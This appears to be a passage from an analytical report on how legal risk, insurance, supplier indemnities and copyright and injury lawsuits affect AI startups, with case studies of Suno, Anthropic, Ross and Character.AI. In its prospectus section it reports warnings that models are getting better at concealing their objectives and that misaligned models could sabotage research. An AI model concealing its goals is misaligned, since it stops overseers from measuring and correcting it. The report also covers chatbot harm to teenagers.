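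Like hurricanes, AI failures can cause thousands of claims at once. Insurers cover hurricanes by spreading the risk around the world and using decades of weather records, but they have no comparable records for AI. In 2025 the Geneva Association applied the industry's standard test of insurability, which the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner devised in 1982, and generative AI failed three of the nine criteria outright. CSIS consistently names two of the three as the maximum possible loss and the insurer's ignorance of what the customer is doing, but it gives the third as the frequency of losses in one place and their average size in another.

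A ruling against fair use would cause correlated losses of this kind for anyone who insured several developers, as it would for a venture fund that held shares in them. But the insurer is in a worse position, because the fund can lose only what it invested and profits if the developers succeed, while the insurer receives the same premium no matter how valuable they become.

### Whether premiums reward safety

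Many people hope that insurance will make AI safer. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI site, says that cyber insurers send applicants long questionnaires and charge less to those with good safeguards, and predicts that AI insurers will do the same. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* describes a similar argument by the trade body techUK, that safer systems will have lower premiums.

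A premium discount for taking a precaution can only reflect losses that the insurer would pay. Suppose a startup has a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution reduces expected harm to society by $500,000 a year. If the startup's policy pays at most $5 million, the precaution saves the insurer only $25,000 a year, and no sensible insurer would offer a larger discount. Low limits therefore bring back the judgment-proof problem, because harm above the limit does not affect the premium. Discounts can make it worthwhile to add a content filter or keep better records, but they are unlikely to cover the cost of a year of extra testing.

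Insurance can also make policyholders less careful, because they no longer bear the whole loss. Insurers counter this with deductibles, conditions and inspections, which work only if the insurer can see what the policyholder is doing. Munich Re can measure a mortgage-screening tool against an agreed error rate, but an insurer would find it much harder to check whether a chatbot company takes sensible care with distressed teenagers.

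History supports both views. American fire insurers founded the body that drafts many of the country's fire codes, and motor insurers paid for the crash tests that changed how manufacturers design cars. Cyber insurance is the closer comparison and did worse. In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff conclude that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover rather than demanding better security. The insurers set shallow requirements, enforced them unevenly, and may have helped finance criminals by routinely reimbursing ransoms.

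The specialist AI insurers say they will do better because testing is part of what they sell. AIUC has the most developed version of this idea, and Trout, who works there, expects the way the insurance market matures to affect how safe AI becomes. That is plausible, but AIUC profits if others believe it. A July 2026 report by AIUC with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that weren't priced for it, which is also an argument for buying AIUC's product. Data on premiums and claims for tested and untested products would be better evidence, but the market is too young to have it.

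### The case for compulsory cover

Governments could require AI companies to buy insurance, as they do with drivers. Massachusetts was the first American state to make car insurance compulsory, in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make insurance mandatory for AI companies, using nuclear power as the model. The main argument for a mandate is, again, the judgment-proof problem.

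An insurance mandate would make venture investors fund premiums for startups that fail as well as those that succeed, even though plaintiffs rarely pursue the failures. If the law required $50 million of cover and insurers charged 2% of that, a startup would owe $1 million a year from the day it launched its product. Four years of premiums would use up everything a company had if it had raised $4 million. Investors would have to count that cost in every valuation, and they would probably fund fewer small companies in risky fields.

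Compulsory cover can also become a ban if insurers will not sell it. In 2012 American and European sanctions cut off liability insurance for ships carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so tanker owners stopped taking the cargo and Iran's exports fell sharply. A government that required AI developers to carry $10 billion of cover today would effectively ban most of them, even if it did not intend to. A low requirement would be affordable but would do little about the largest harms, which are the strongest reason for a mandate.

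Governments have solved similar shortages by covering the largest losses themselves. The US has done so for nuclear accidents since 1957 and for terrorism since 2002, and Britain set up a pool for terrorism insurance in 1993 after IRA bombs drove reinsurers out. CSIS thinks an AI version would need a different design. The US has about a hundred commercial reactors, at known sites and under a single regulator, so an official can easily tell when an accident has happened and who must pay first. A faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies in different industries, and they would disagree over whether the model was to blame.

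CSIS would therefore begin with licensed independent inspectors and a national database of AI incidents, and prepare a federal backstop for later. This order makes sense because data and inspections would help insurers whether or not cover became compulsory, whereas starting with a backstop would relieve developers of their worst losses before anyone could charge them for the risk. China, by contrast, issued guidelines in March 2026 that call for state-supported risk reserves behind insurance for AI and other favoured technologies. That spreads cover faster but moves part of the cost from companies to the public.

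### What the model providers promise their customers

A company can also pass on legal risk through an indemnity from its model supplier. Five large providers of generative AI announced indemnities for copyright or wider infringement claims in 2023, when business customers worried about being sued for using the output. The table gives the terms at launch, but providers revise their contracts, and a customer's rights depend on the version it signed.

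| Provider | Announced | What it promised to cover | Who qualified, and on what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | June | Claims over images from its Firefly generator | Business customers on eligible plans |
| Microsoft | September | Copyright claims over the output of its Copilot products | Paying business customers who used the built-in filters |
| Google | October | Claims over its training data and over output | Cloud customers who did not set out to infringe |
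| OpenAI | November | Copyright claims against customers | Business and developer accounts, but not free users |
| Anthropic | December | Copyright claims over its services and their output | Commercial customers, for authorised use |

The companies made broadly similar promises but took on different risks. Adobe had trained Firefly mainly on stock images that it had rights to use and on works whose copyright had expired, so its risk was small. The other four had trained on large amounts of web material. Google was unusual in explicitly separating claims over its own training from claims over what a customer generated.

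Providers limited much of their risk through conditions and exclusions. When Microsoft extended its indemnity to companies building their own products on OpenAI's models, it required them to install specified safeguards and test the result. OpenAI's terms excluded claims where the customer should have known that the output infringed, had switched off filters, had altered the output, or had no right to the material it put in. These clauses resemble the conditions in an insurance policy, but a provider is better placed than an insurer to set them because it built the model and knows what its filters catch.

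Customers bear the cost of most other harms themselves. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to the fees paid in the twelve months before the event. Anthropic and other providers have comparable limits, according to CSIS. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google make an exception for intellectual property, but their indemnities do not cover deaths and injuries, discrimination, defamation, fraud, cyberattacks or regulators' penalties. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that some of its indemnities have no cap, Sellers reports.

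### How an indemnity moves the loss

Suppose a startup sells an advertising tool built on a large provider's model. It pays the provider $300,000 a year and has promised to cover its customers for any claim arising from the tool. A retailer uses the tool to write a campaign, and an author sues the retailer for copying. The claim costs $3 million.

1. The retailer sends the claim to the startup, which owes it $3 million under their contract.
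2. The startup sends the claim to the provider. If the startup kept to the conditions, the provider takes over the defence and pays.
3. The provider claims on its own insurance if it has any that applies.
4. The provider's shareholders bear the rest. If the company is worth $300 billion, the full $3 million is 0.001% of its value.

A copyright claim over AI output could end a startup that has no indemnity from its model provider. If the startup has a sound indemnity, an investor can leave much of that risk out of the valuation.

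Now suppose the tool writes an advertisement wrongly claiming that a snack contains no nuts, and a shopper's injury costs the retailer $3 million. The startup still owes the full amount because it promised to cover any claim, while the provider's indemnity covers only intellectual property. Even if the startup could show that the provider had broken their contract, it would recover at most $300,000, and CSIS notes that such contracts typically contain no promise about how well the model performs. That leaves the startup owing at least $2.7 million, which its insurance might cover unless the insurer has excluded generative AI.

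The startup in this example caused part of its own problem by promising customers more than its supplier had promised it. Gardner and Rubin warn that an indemnity for anything "arising out of" a tool's use can make the seller an insurer of whatever the customer does with the tool. A founder can narrow the promise, cap it, or charge for it. A young company trying to win its first large customer may have to accept the customer's wording, so investors should read those contracts as carefully as the company's list of lawsuits.

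A startup that builds on another company's model still bears the risk of whatever it adds. If it trains the model further on books it had no right to copy, the authors' claim concerns the startup's own conduct. Anthropic states in its terms for schools that it is not responsible for features that third parties supply through its service, so a startup that offers such a feature to a school cannot count on Anthropic to take responsibility for it. Startups that train their own models, as Suno and Midjourney did, have no larger supplier to cover claims over that training, and their business customers may expect an indemnity from them.

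A provider that indemnifies its customers in effect insures them without charging a separate premium. If it has 100,000 business customers and one in 10,000 faces a $3 million claim each year, it should expect to pay $30 million a year, a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue. If a court then ruled that the model's ordinary output infringed, and 1% of customers faced claims of the same size, the cost would be $3 billion, plus whatever the provider owed for its own copying.

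The indemnities that Microsoft and Google offer customers are better evidence of the companies' expectations than an investor's remark to a journalist, because the companies can afford to pay and would lose money if they were wrong. But they may have other reasons to offer them. Copyright owners prefer to sue the developer, which has more money than its customers, so an indemnity may cost little even if the legal risk is high. It also helps sell the product.

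An indemnity from a small developer is weaker evidence of low legal risk than one from a large company. A startup worth $50 million that loses its own copyright case will probably be bankrupt before any customer claims under the indemnity, so the promise costs its shareholders almost nothing and hardly protects the customer. A careful customer will therefore ask for proof of insurance or buy from a larger company. Legal risk can thus reduce a small developer's sales even if nobody sues it, and an investor who counts only the expected cost of lawsuits will miss that loss.

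## Company valuations before and after copyright lawsuits

A valuation is better evidence of what investors believe than a remark to a journalist, because investors have put in money at that price. Suno is the most useful company to examine because it trains its own models, so it cannot pass claims over training to a larger supplier, and it has three published valuations from before and after a major copyright suit.

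### Suno's funding and lawsuits

| Date | Legal event | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | – | $125 million, at a reported valuation of $500 million |
| June 2024 | Universal, Sony and Warner sue over 560 recordings | – |
| November 2025 | Warner settles | $250 million, at $2.45 billion |
| Spring 2026 | Universal and Sony ask to add 61,026 recordings | – |
| June 2026 | – | More than $400 million, at $5.4 billion |
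| July 2026 | A Munich court rules against Suno | – |
| September 2026 | Universal and Sony file a second suit, over 60,202 recordings | – |

Unnamed sources gave The Information the first valuation, according to Music Business Worldwide. The other two appear in Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026).

Suno's valuation rose almost elevenfold in two years, but part of the increase is the cash that investors put in. If the later figures are post-money, Suno was worth $2.2 billion before the November investment and $5 billion before the June investment. On that basis, a share bought in May 2024 rose about ninefold in value, even though the three largest record companies sued Suno in June 2024.

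One of Suno's early investors had said in March 2024 that he expected the lawsuit, so the $500 million price may already have included a discount for it. A company's value changes on the day of a lawsuit only if the suit is better or worse than investors had assumed. A rising price therefore does not show that they thought the risk was zero.

The possible damages grew even faster than the company. The table applies the range of US statutory damages to both lists of recordings.

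| Award per recording | 560 recordings | 61,026 recordings | Share of the $5.4 billion valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750 (the minimum) | $420,000 | $46 million | 0.8% |
| $3,000 (what Anthropic paid per book) | $1.7 million | $183 million | 3.4% |
| $30,000 (the most without wilful infringement) | $16.8 million | $1.8 billion | 34% |
| $150,000 (the maximum) | $84 million | $9.15 billion | 170% |

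In June 2024, the most a court could have awarded for the 560 recordings at issue was about a sixth of Suno's value. By June 2026, the labels were asking for permission to claim up to 1.7 times Suno's value, based on a longer list of recordings. Investors still paid more than twice the November 2025 price.

Suno's investors may have expected the labels to sue over more recordings. According to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), the labels say they named 560 recordings only as examples, because Suno would not disclose its training data, and identified the rest once the court gave them access. Suno had also admitted to training on tens of millions of recordings. On August 18, Judge Dennis Saylor refused to enlarge the original case but suggested a separate one, which the labels filed a month later.

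Suno could survive paying most of the amounts in the table. The money it raised in June would have covered the minimum more than eight times, and a settlement at Anthropic's rate would have used less than half of it. Only large awards for wilful infringement would bankrupt the company. The investors may have carefully estimated that such awards were unlikely, or they may have invested without estimating their likelihood.

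### Warner's settlement and the licensed models

Warner left the suit in the same month that Suno raised money at a $2.45 billion valuation. Lazarus reports that Suno acquired Songkick, Warner's concert-discovery app, as part of the settlement. According to *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026), the agreement also protects Suno from damages for its past use of Warner's music. The companies have not published the terms. Investors negotiating the November round may have known that a settlement was close, so nobody can tell how much of the increase in valuation came from lower legal risk and how much from Suno's growth.

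A trade report that Suno had also settled with Universal is wrong. Universal is a plaintiff in the September 2026 suit.

By September Suno had launched a new generation of models, v6, and said it would retire the old ones. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, said in Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* that Suno had trained v6 on licensed Warner music and data from its own users. Suno was also adding music from BMG and from artists who distribute through Believe, which had blocked the distribution of Suno-made songs that April. These agreements give rights holders a share of revenue, but Brody would not say how much.

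Universal and Sony argue that the new models infringe too. Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* that their complaint alleges Suno used knowledge distillation, which means training a new model to reproduce an older one's behaviour. The labels call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". Brody told Axios that Suno built v6 from the ground up, but acknowledged that it incorporated technical lessons and users' preferences from the earlier models. If the labels win this argument, a developer that trained without permission could not remove its legal exposure by buying licences for the next model. It might also have to discard everything it learned from the old one.

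The licensing deals may also have increased Suno's risk. Universal and Sony cite the agreements with Warner, BMG and Believe as proof that a market exists for licensing music to AI companies. Harm to the market for a work counts against fair use, so each settlement gives the other owners better evidence.

A permanent revenue share may be a bigger risk to investors than a verdict. Streaming services such as Spotify pay roughly two-thirds of their revenue to rights holders. Suno reported annual recurring revenue of $300 million in February 2026, and two-thirds of that would be $200 million a year. A one-time payment for all 61,026 recordings at Anthropic's rate would be less, at $183 million. Suno may actually pay a far lower share than streaming services do. The June investors presumably saw the Warner contract before they invested, which suggests they considered its cost tolerable.

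### Rulings since Suno's last round

Suno was valued at $5.4 billion before its first defeat in court. On July 31, 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and music publishers. GEMA had prompted Suno with the lyrics, title and style of well-known songs such as "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool", without describing the melody, and Suno produced songs with recognisable parts of the originals. GEMA repeated each prompt between four and 176 times, depending on the song.

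Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that, under the ruling, a model contains a copy of a song if it can reproduce the song from a simple prompt. European law allows some copying for data mining, but the judges decided that this exception does not cover permanent copies inside a model. They also held Suno, rather than its users, responsible for the infringing songs. GEMA's repeated prompting will probably be a central issue on appeal, since Suno says GEMA deliberately narrowed its prompts to get the matches.

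The court ordered Suno to stop infringing and held it liable for damages but has not yet set the amount. Suno must also disclose what it earned from the infringement, according to DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026). The judges also considered the American fair-use factors and rejected the defence, partly because Suno's models could reproduce the songs. Their opinion on American law does not bind American judges, and the judgment is not final.

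GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, told DW that he wants Suno to negotiate licences and does not want to destroy it. But he hopes that licence fees will make AI music as expensive as music made by people. An investor in Suno might find that almost as worrying as a ban, because much of the product's appeal is that users can make a new song for almost nothing.

In the United States, Suno's October answer to the labels' second suit pleads fair use and copyright misuse, a defence that accuses copyright owners of abusing their rights, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Ten days later, Suno asked Judge Saylor to pause that suit until he rules on fair use in the 2024 case. Motions that could decide the 2024 case are due by June 22, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), so Suno could easily raise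 money again before he rules.

Winning on fair use might not end the dispute for Suno. The labels also accuse it of getting around YouTube's "rolling cipher", a technical measure that makes audio files hard to download. US law sets separate damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If each of the 60,202 recordings counted as one act, those damages would be between $12 million and $151 million. Suno disputes that the law covers the cipher, and argues that the 2024 case may settle the question.

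The record industry has also tried to use the Ross litigation against Suno. Its trade body and the music publishers' association filed a joint brief supporting Thomson Reuters, which quoted Suno's statement that it trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) compares the industry's evidence of market harm with newer figures from the streaming service Deezer. Deezer was receiving more than 50,000 AI-generated tracks a day in November 2025, 34% of new deliveries, and nearly 90,000 a day by July 2026, more than half. Rapid growth in AI music supports a high valuation for Suno, but it also supports the labels' claim that AI songs are crowding out theirs. The Third Circuit's ruling against Ross doesn't bind the Massachusetts court hearing the case against Suno,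 and the record industry's brief is an argument by an interested party.

### Udio

Suno's rival Udio would be an ideal comparison, but investors have not published a similar series of prices for it. The labels sued both companies in June 2024 over the same kind of training. Udio then settled with Universal and Warner, while Suno settled only with Warner. Sony is still suing Udio and, as Moon (2026) notes in *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*, is the only major label without a Udio deal.

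Sony's second suit against Udio, filed in July 2026, covers 30,000 tracks, according to Mixmag's *Sony Music sues Udio again*. The maximum statutory damages would be $4.5 billion. Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports that Sony filed the suit after a court refused to let it expand its original case. Universal and Sony did the same against Suno two months later.

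When Udio settled with Universal in October 2025, it stopped letting users download the songs they made. According to Lazarus, it also reportedly agreed to give the industry a cut of what users generate. Suno kept downloads, kept fighting Universal in court and raised far more money. But Suno was probably the more popular product before either company made a deal, and investors in a growing company can fund a longer court case, so its larger fundraising isn't good evidence that investors reward companies for refusing to settle. The comparison also doesn't show which company will be worth more after a final ruling.

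### Anthropic's settlement with authors

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. The sum was very large for a copyright case, but it was only 0.8% of the $183 billion at which investors had just valued the company. By May 2026 the valuation had risen to $965 billion, and the settlement was less than 0.2% of it.

The order of events makes the 2025 valuation hard to interpret. Anthropic and the authors told the court on August 26 that they had reached a deal. Anthropic announced its funding round, at a $183 billion valuation, on September 2, and the settlement amount became public on September 5. Investors may have learned the amount privately. If they did not, they bought shares in a company that faced a trial over about 500,000 books, with possible damages from $375 million to $75 billion.

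Even serious concern about the copyright trial might not have changed Anthropic's valuation much. If an investor had seen a 10% chance of a $37.5 billion award, half the maximum, the expected loss would have been $3.75 billion, or about 2% of the valuation. That is small compared with the uncertainty in any forecast of Anthropic's revenue.

Anthropic is paying the settlement in four instalments: $300 million after the court's preliminary approval, $300 million after final approval, and two payments of $450 million each, plus interest. It paid the first $450 million on August 19, 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The last payment is due on September 25, 2027, but a funding event can make it due earlier, within 30 days of the event.

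That arrangement helps both sides. The authors were in effect lending $900 million to a company that was spending heavily on chips, and the clause lets them collect soon after new money comes in, before the company can spend it. Anthropic avoided paying the full amount while its shares were worth less. Raising $450 million would have meant selling 0.25% of the company at the September 2025 valuation, but only 0.05% at the May 2026 valuation. The instalments therefore made the settlement cheaper for existing shareholders, provided the company kept growing.

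Anthropic still faced copyright claims after the settlement, since the music publishers' case over song lyrics was still open in October 2026. A second large payment would give investors reason to think such costs are recurring.

### The prospectus and the Pentagon

Companies that list their shares must warn buyers about risks, and Anthropic's warnings are unusually long. Nolan reports that they fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages. Besides the familiar warnings about competition and regulation, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said its models do a growing share of its coding and research, so misaligned models could undermine that work and introduce weaknesses into later models. It also warned that models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may make their safety harder to measure. Nolan's list of the most striking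 risks includes possible nationalisation and the reputation of the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Companies list even remote risks to protect themselves from shareholder suits, so these warnings are weak evidence about price. Buyers consider the warnings together and pay a single price, so the roughly $1.5 trillion valuation at listing does not show how much, if anything, they took off for each risk.

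The Pentagon dispute was a risk that had already materialised. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded in February 2026 by announcing a federal government ban on Anthropic's products. The Department of War also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that threaten national security.

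Courts have disagreed about the government's designation of Anthropic. On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled largely for the company and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its speech. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The prospectus warns that the dispute could damage the company's reputation however it ends, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

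Anthropic's valuation reached $965 billion three months after Trump's order, but investors may still have thought the dispute was harmful. The military contract was worth at most $200 million, a tiny amount compared with the company's revenue, and the larger danger was that other customers would leave. Demand for Claude was growing so quickly that losing several percent of future sales would not have visibly affected the valuation. Some investors may also have seen the designation as temporary, since a later administration could withdraw it, whereas a court's ruling on fair use would be harder to reverse.

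Some analysts try to score such risks one by one. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 and forecast that the prospectus would move it to between 5.5 and 8.5. It also warned that a "risk premium" would stay in the price unless Anthropic showed how it would avoid depending on particular vendors after 2029. These scores rank concerns, but analysts would need to put a dollar figure on them before anyone could check whether the market agreed.

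### Ross Intelligence

Ross, the legal search startup that lost to Thomson Reuters in the Third Circuit, shut down before it could outgrow its lawsuit. It began in 2014 as a student project at the University of Toronto and raised $4.3 million in 2015 and $8.7 million in 2017, according to LawNext's *Legal Research Company ROSS to Shut Down* (2020). Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020, and the founders immediately said the suit would interfere with raising money or merging with another company.

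ROSS Intelligence announced its closure seven months later. Its *Announcement* (2020) says that the company had been "unable to raise another round of funding" and that its bank account was running out. The founders also complained about the expense of litigation, but insurance covered the legal costs, and the company continued the case after closing. Investors' refusal to put in more money was therefore probably more damaging than the legal bills.

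No court had ruled on the merits by then. At a hearing the month before, the judge appeared to doubt whether Thomson Reuters had enough facts to support its claim that Ross used its material. Investors evidently did not wait for a ruling. Ross lost on fair use in 2025 and again on appeal, so those who stayed away were right about the result, but a lawsuit with a weaker claim might have had the same effect on a company with so little cash.

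Ross's founders had an obvious reason to blame Thomson Reuters, but other explanations are possible. Ross had gone three years without announcing a funding round, and 2020 was a difficult year for many small companies. Suno, by contrast, had raised $125 million one month before the record labels sued it.

The plaintiffs also had different incentives to settle. Record companies earn money by licensing music, so they can profit from an AI company that survives. Thomson Reuters competed with Ross and had little reason to license its headnotes to it. Investors should therefore consider what a plaintiff would gain from a settlement. A potential licensor may settle for a fee, while a suit by a direct competitor is more likely to put the startup out of business.

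### What a $5.4 billion price can mean

Investors with very different beliefs about legal risk can arrive at the same price. Suppose investors in Suno thought the lawsuits would either do no harm or make the company worthless. Each row of the table gives a valuation of $5.4 billion.

| Chance that the lawsuits destroy Suno | Value of Suno if they do not |
|---|---|
| 0% | $5.4 billion |
| 10% | $6 billion |
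| 20% | $6.75 billion |
| 50% | $10.8 billion |

A startup's valuation is what it would be worth if it survived, multiplied by its chance of survival. Outsiders know only the valuation, so they cannot tell from a figure of $5.4 billion whether investors saw no risk of ruin or a one-in-five chance of it.

Suno's revenue is little help in estimating what the company would be worth without lawsuits. At $300 million in annual recurring revenue, $5.4 billion is 18 times revenue and $6.75 billion is 22.5 times. The multiples investors pay for fast-growing AI companies ordinarily vary by more than that, depending on margins, growth and how long they expect customers to stay.

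The terms of the shares make the price even less informative. The June investors put in about $400 million for roughly 7.4% of Suno. If a terrible judgment led to the company being sold for $1 billion, a 7.4% share of the proceeds would be $74 million. But with an ordinary liquidation preference, the June investors would get their $400 million back in full, since the three rounds together raised only about $775 million. They would lose no money even though the company had lost more than four-fifths of its value, so they could rationally have given little weight to any outcome that didn't destroy nearly all of it. Suno has not published the terms, so their protection may be stronger or weaker than this.

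A second price on the day of a ruling would be much more informative. If Suno's shares traded publicly and the company's value jumped from $5.4 billion to $6.75 billion when it won on fair use, that would imply investors had put the chance of ruin at about 20%. Private companies get a new price only when they raise money, and they usually do so when the news is good. Larger shareholders publish estimates between rounds. Amazon, for example, marked up its preferred stock in Anthropic by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, AllMind reports. But such estimates tend to follow the latest round, so they rarely reflect an independent judgment about a court case.

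### Missing companies and missing comparisons

Funding announcements cover only companies that raised money. Suppose that ten startups worth $100 million each face a copyright suit. Five close, as Ross did, because they cannot raise another round, and the other five reach $400 million. A journalist who looked up the sued companies with recent valuations would find that every one had quadrupled, although the average value of all ten had only doubled, to $200 million.

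Now suppose that ten similar startups faced no suit, and that seven reached $400 million and three closed, for an average value of $280 million. In this example the lawsuits cut the average value by 29%, although every surviving company, sued or not, quadrupled in value. Well-known companies can drop out too, as Character.AI did when it collapsed after suits over harm to its users.

Growth also hides legal discounts because investors usually pay lower multiples as a company gets bigger. Amy Wu Martin of Menlo Ventures told Fortune that the company had grown fourfold since Menlo first invested. Its valuation rose 2.2-fold over roughly the same period. If she was talking about revenue, investors in June paid about 45% less for each dollar of it than investors in November had. Fear of the labels' claims over 61,026 recordings could explain part of that fall, but so could the company's growth,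 and she may have been counting users or songs.

Success can also cause lawsuits, because copyright owners rarely pursue a company with few users and little money. Record labels sued Suno weeks after it raised $125 million and reported 10 million users. A simple comparison would therefore tend to show higher valuations for sued startups than for others, even if every lawsuit reduced the value of its target.

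A fair test of the lawsuit's effect requires a similar company that was not sued. Casetext, one of the legal research firms that took over Ross's customers, is an imperfect comparison because it had a different product, different founders, and early access to GPT-4, which was released two years after Ross shut its platform. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext in 2023 for $650 million, fifty times what Ross had raised in its two announced rounds. Some of that gap is surely due to the lawsuit, but there is no way to say how much.

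Anthropic is also a poor comparison for Suno. Its valuation rose more than fivefold between September 2025 and May 2026, while Suno's rose 2.2-fold between November and June. But Anthropic had its own copyright suits, sells mostly to businesses and needed far more capital, so the difference could have many causes.

Anthropic's listing will give researchers a price every trading day. When Judge Stein rules on fair use in the OpenAI cases, the change in Anthropic's share price over the next few minutes will roughly measure how much the decision surprised investors. A 2% rise on a company worth $1.5 trillion would be $30 billion, twenty times its settlement with authors. If the price stays flat, investors might not care about copyright, or they might think that a favourable ruling helps Anthropic's competitors just as much.

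## Lawsuits over harm to users and what companies changed

If legal risk affects what AI startups build, the effect should be easiest to see in injury suits, because a company accused of injuring its users can still prevent further injuries by changing its product. Copyright suits mostly concern works that a developer copied years earlier, and the developer can pay for that copying but cannot undo it. Character.AI, a chatbot company, has the longest record. It went from a $1 billion valuation to bankruptcy in three and a half years and faced injury suits for the last two.

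### The investors who sold first

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters or create their own. In March 2023 a16z led a $150 million round at a valuation of $1 billion. On August 2, 2024, Google rehired both founders, took on more than two dozen of their researchers and bought a non-exclusive licence to the company's models. The deal was reportedly worth $2.7 billion (PYMNTS, *Google Reportedly Spent $2.7 Billion to Rehire Character.AI Founder*).

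Part of that money went to the venture investors, who were to get $88 a share, about two and a half times the 2023 price, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. If the $1 billion was a post-money valuation, the $150 million had bought 15% of the company, and the investors who put it in got back about $375 million after 17 months. None of the venture investors kept a stake, Axios reported in *Google's deal for Character.AI is about fundraising fatigue* (2024). Homebrew, an early investor, thanked Shazeer and wished the company well in *Congrats to Character.ai on its Agreement With Google* (2024).

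Megan Garcia sued Character.AI on October 22, 2024, less than twelve weeks after its deal with Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had started using the app in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024, at age 14. The conversations in her complaint took place while the venture funds owned their shares, but she sued after they had sold. In theory, early investors still pay for a risk like this if the buyer lowers the price to account for it, but Google mainly wanted the founders.

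The investors may not have anticipated the lawsuit. The Information reported that employees were worried before the deal about how the product affected children, but did not say whether the investors knew of those worries. The buyout valued the company at about $2.5 billion, half the $5 billion that Character.AI had earlier discussed with investors, according to PYMNTS. Legal risk might account for some of that gap. Axios gave a simpler reason for the sale, that the founders were tired of raising the enormous sums needed to train their own models.

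After the buyout, Character.AI distributed its ownership among its employees, according to EM360Tech. The employees who stayed to run the app therefore held the shares when the lawsuits came.

Google had bought a licence instead of the company, which normally leaves the seller's liabilities with the seller. Sisco (2025), in *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots*, reported that US antitrust officials asked whether Google had chosen this structure to avoid a merger review. Google told Sisco that it had no ownership stake. Garcia sued Google anyway. Lawyers for the families argued that the founders had developed the underlying technology while working on Google's own chatbot, LaMDA (Fortune, 2026). Google failed to get the case dismissed and later joined the settlements. The next large company to negotiate such a deal has a reason to ask whether users have been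 injured, and to offer less if they have.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care. The rule covers products, and courts have usually refused to extend it to ideas or words. Character.AI also argued that the US Constitution's free speech protections covered its chatbots' output.

In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) partly granted the companies' requests to dismiss Garcia's case. Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Under this test a missing age check is a design choice and a remark about suicide is closer to expression, but the two are hard to separate in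 practice. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She also declined to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech at that stage.

The ruling gave plaintiffs' lawyers a reason to focus on features that a company can change, such as age checks and parental controls. It is a weaker precedent than it looks, because Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties settled before a jury or an appeals court could examine them. The law professor Eric Goldman predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the ruling would lead lawyers to bring more cases, which might fail or might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". More suits did follow, although two Texas families had sued Character.AI in December 2024, before Conway ruled.

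Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, but did not publish the terms, so investors can't use the settlements to estimate an expected loss. Anthropic's settlement with authors set a price per book, but nobody outside these five cases knows how much it costs to settle a claim over a teenager's death. The settlements also did not bind public authorities. Kentucky sued Character.AI that same week, becoming the first state to bring such a case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

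### What Character.AI changed

Character.AI's first changes came quickly and cost little. Within a day of Garcia's filing, the company announced pop-ups that direct users in distress to a suicide helpline. Three days after the Texas families sued, it announced a separate, more restrictive model for teenagers. Three days is too short to train and test a model, so the company must have started this work earlier, perhaps because of Garcia's suit. The filings probably had more effect on the timing of the announcements than on the decision to make the changes.

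Character.AI took a year to make the expensive change, announcing on October 29, 2025, that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations by November 25. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit that would shrink over the following weeks. The initial limit was loose. Six weeks earlier, Garcia (2025) had told a Senate committee that, according to public reporting, users averaged more than two hours a day with the chatbots. Teenagers could still make stories and videos after the change, and the Kentucky Attorney General later complained that it was not a complete ban.

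A lot happened in the seven weeks before the announcement:

- September 11: the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, questioned Character.AI and six other companies about children.
- September 15: another family sued, in Montoya v. Character Technologies.
- September 16: Garcia and other parents testified in the Senate.
- October 13: California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots.
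- October 28: senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

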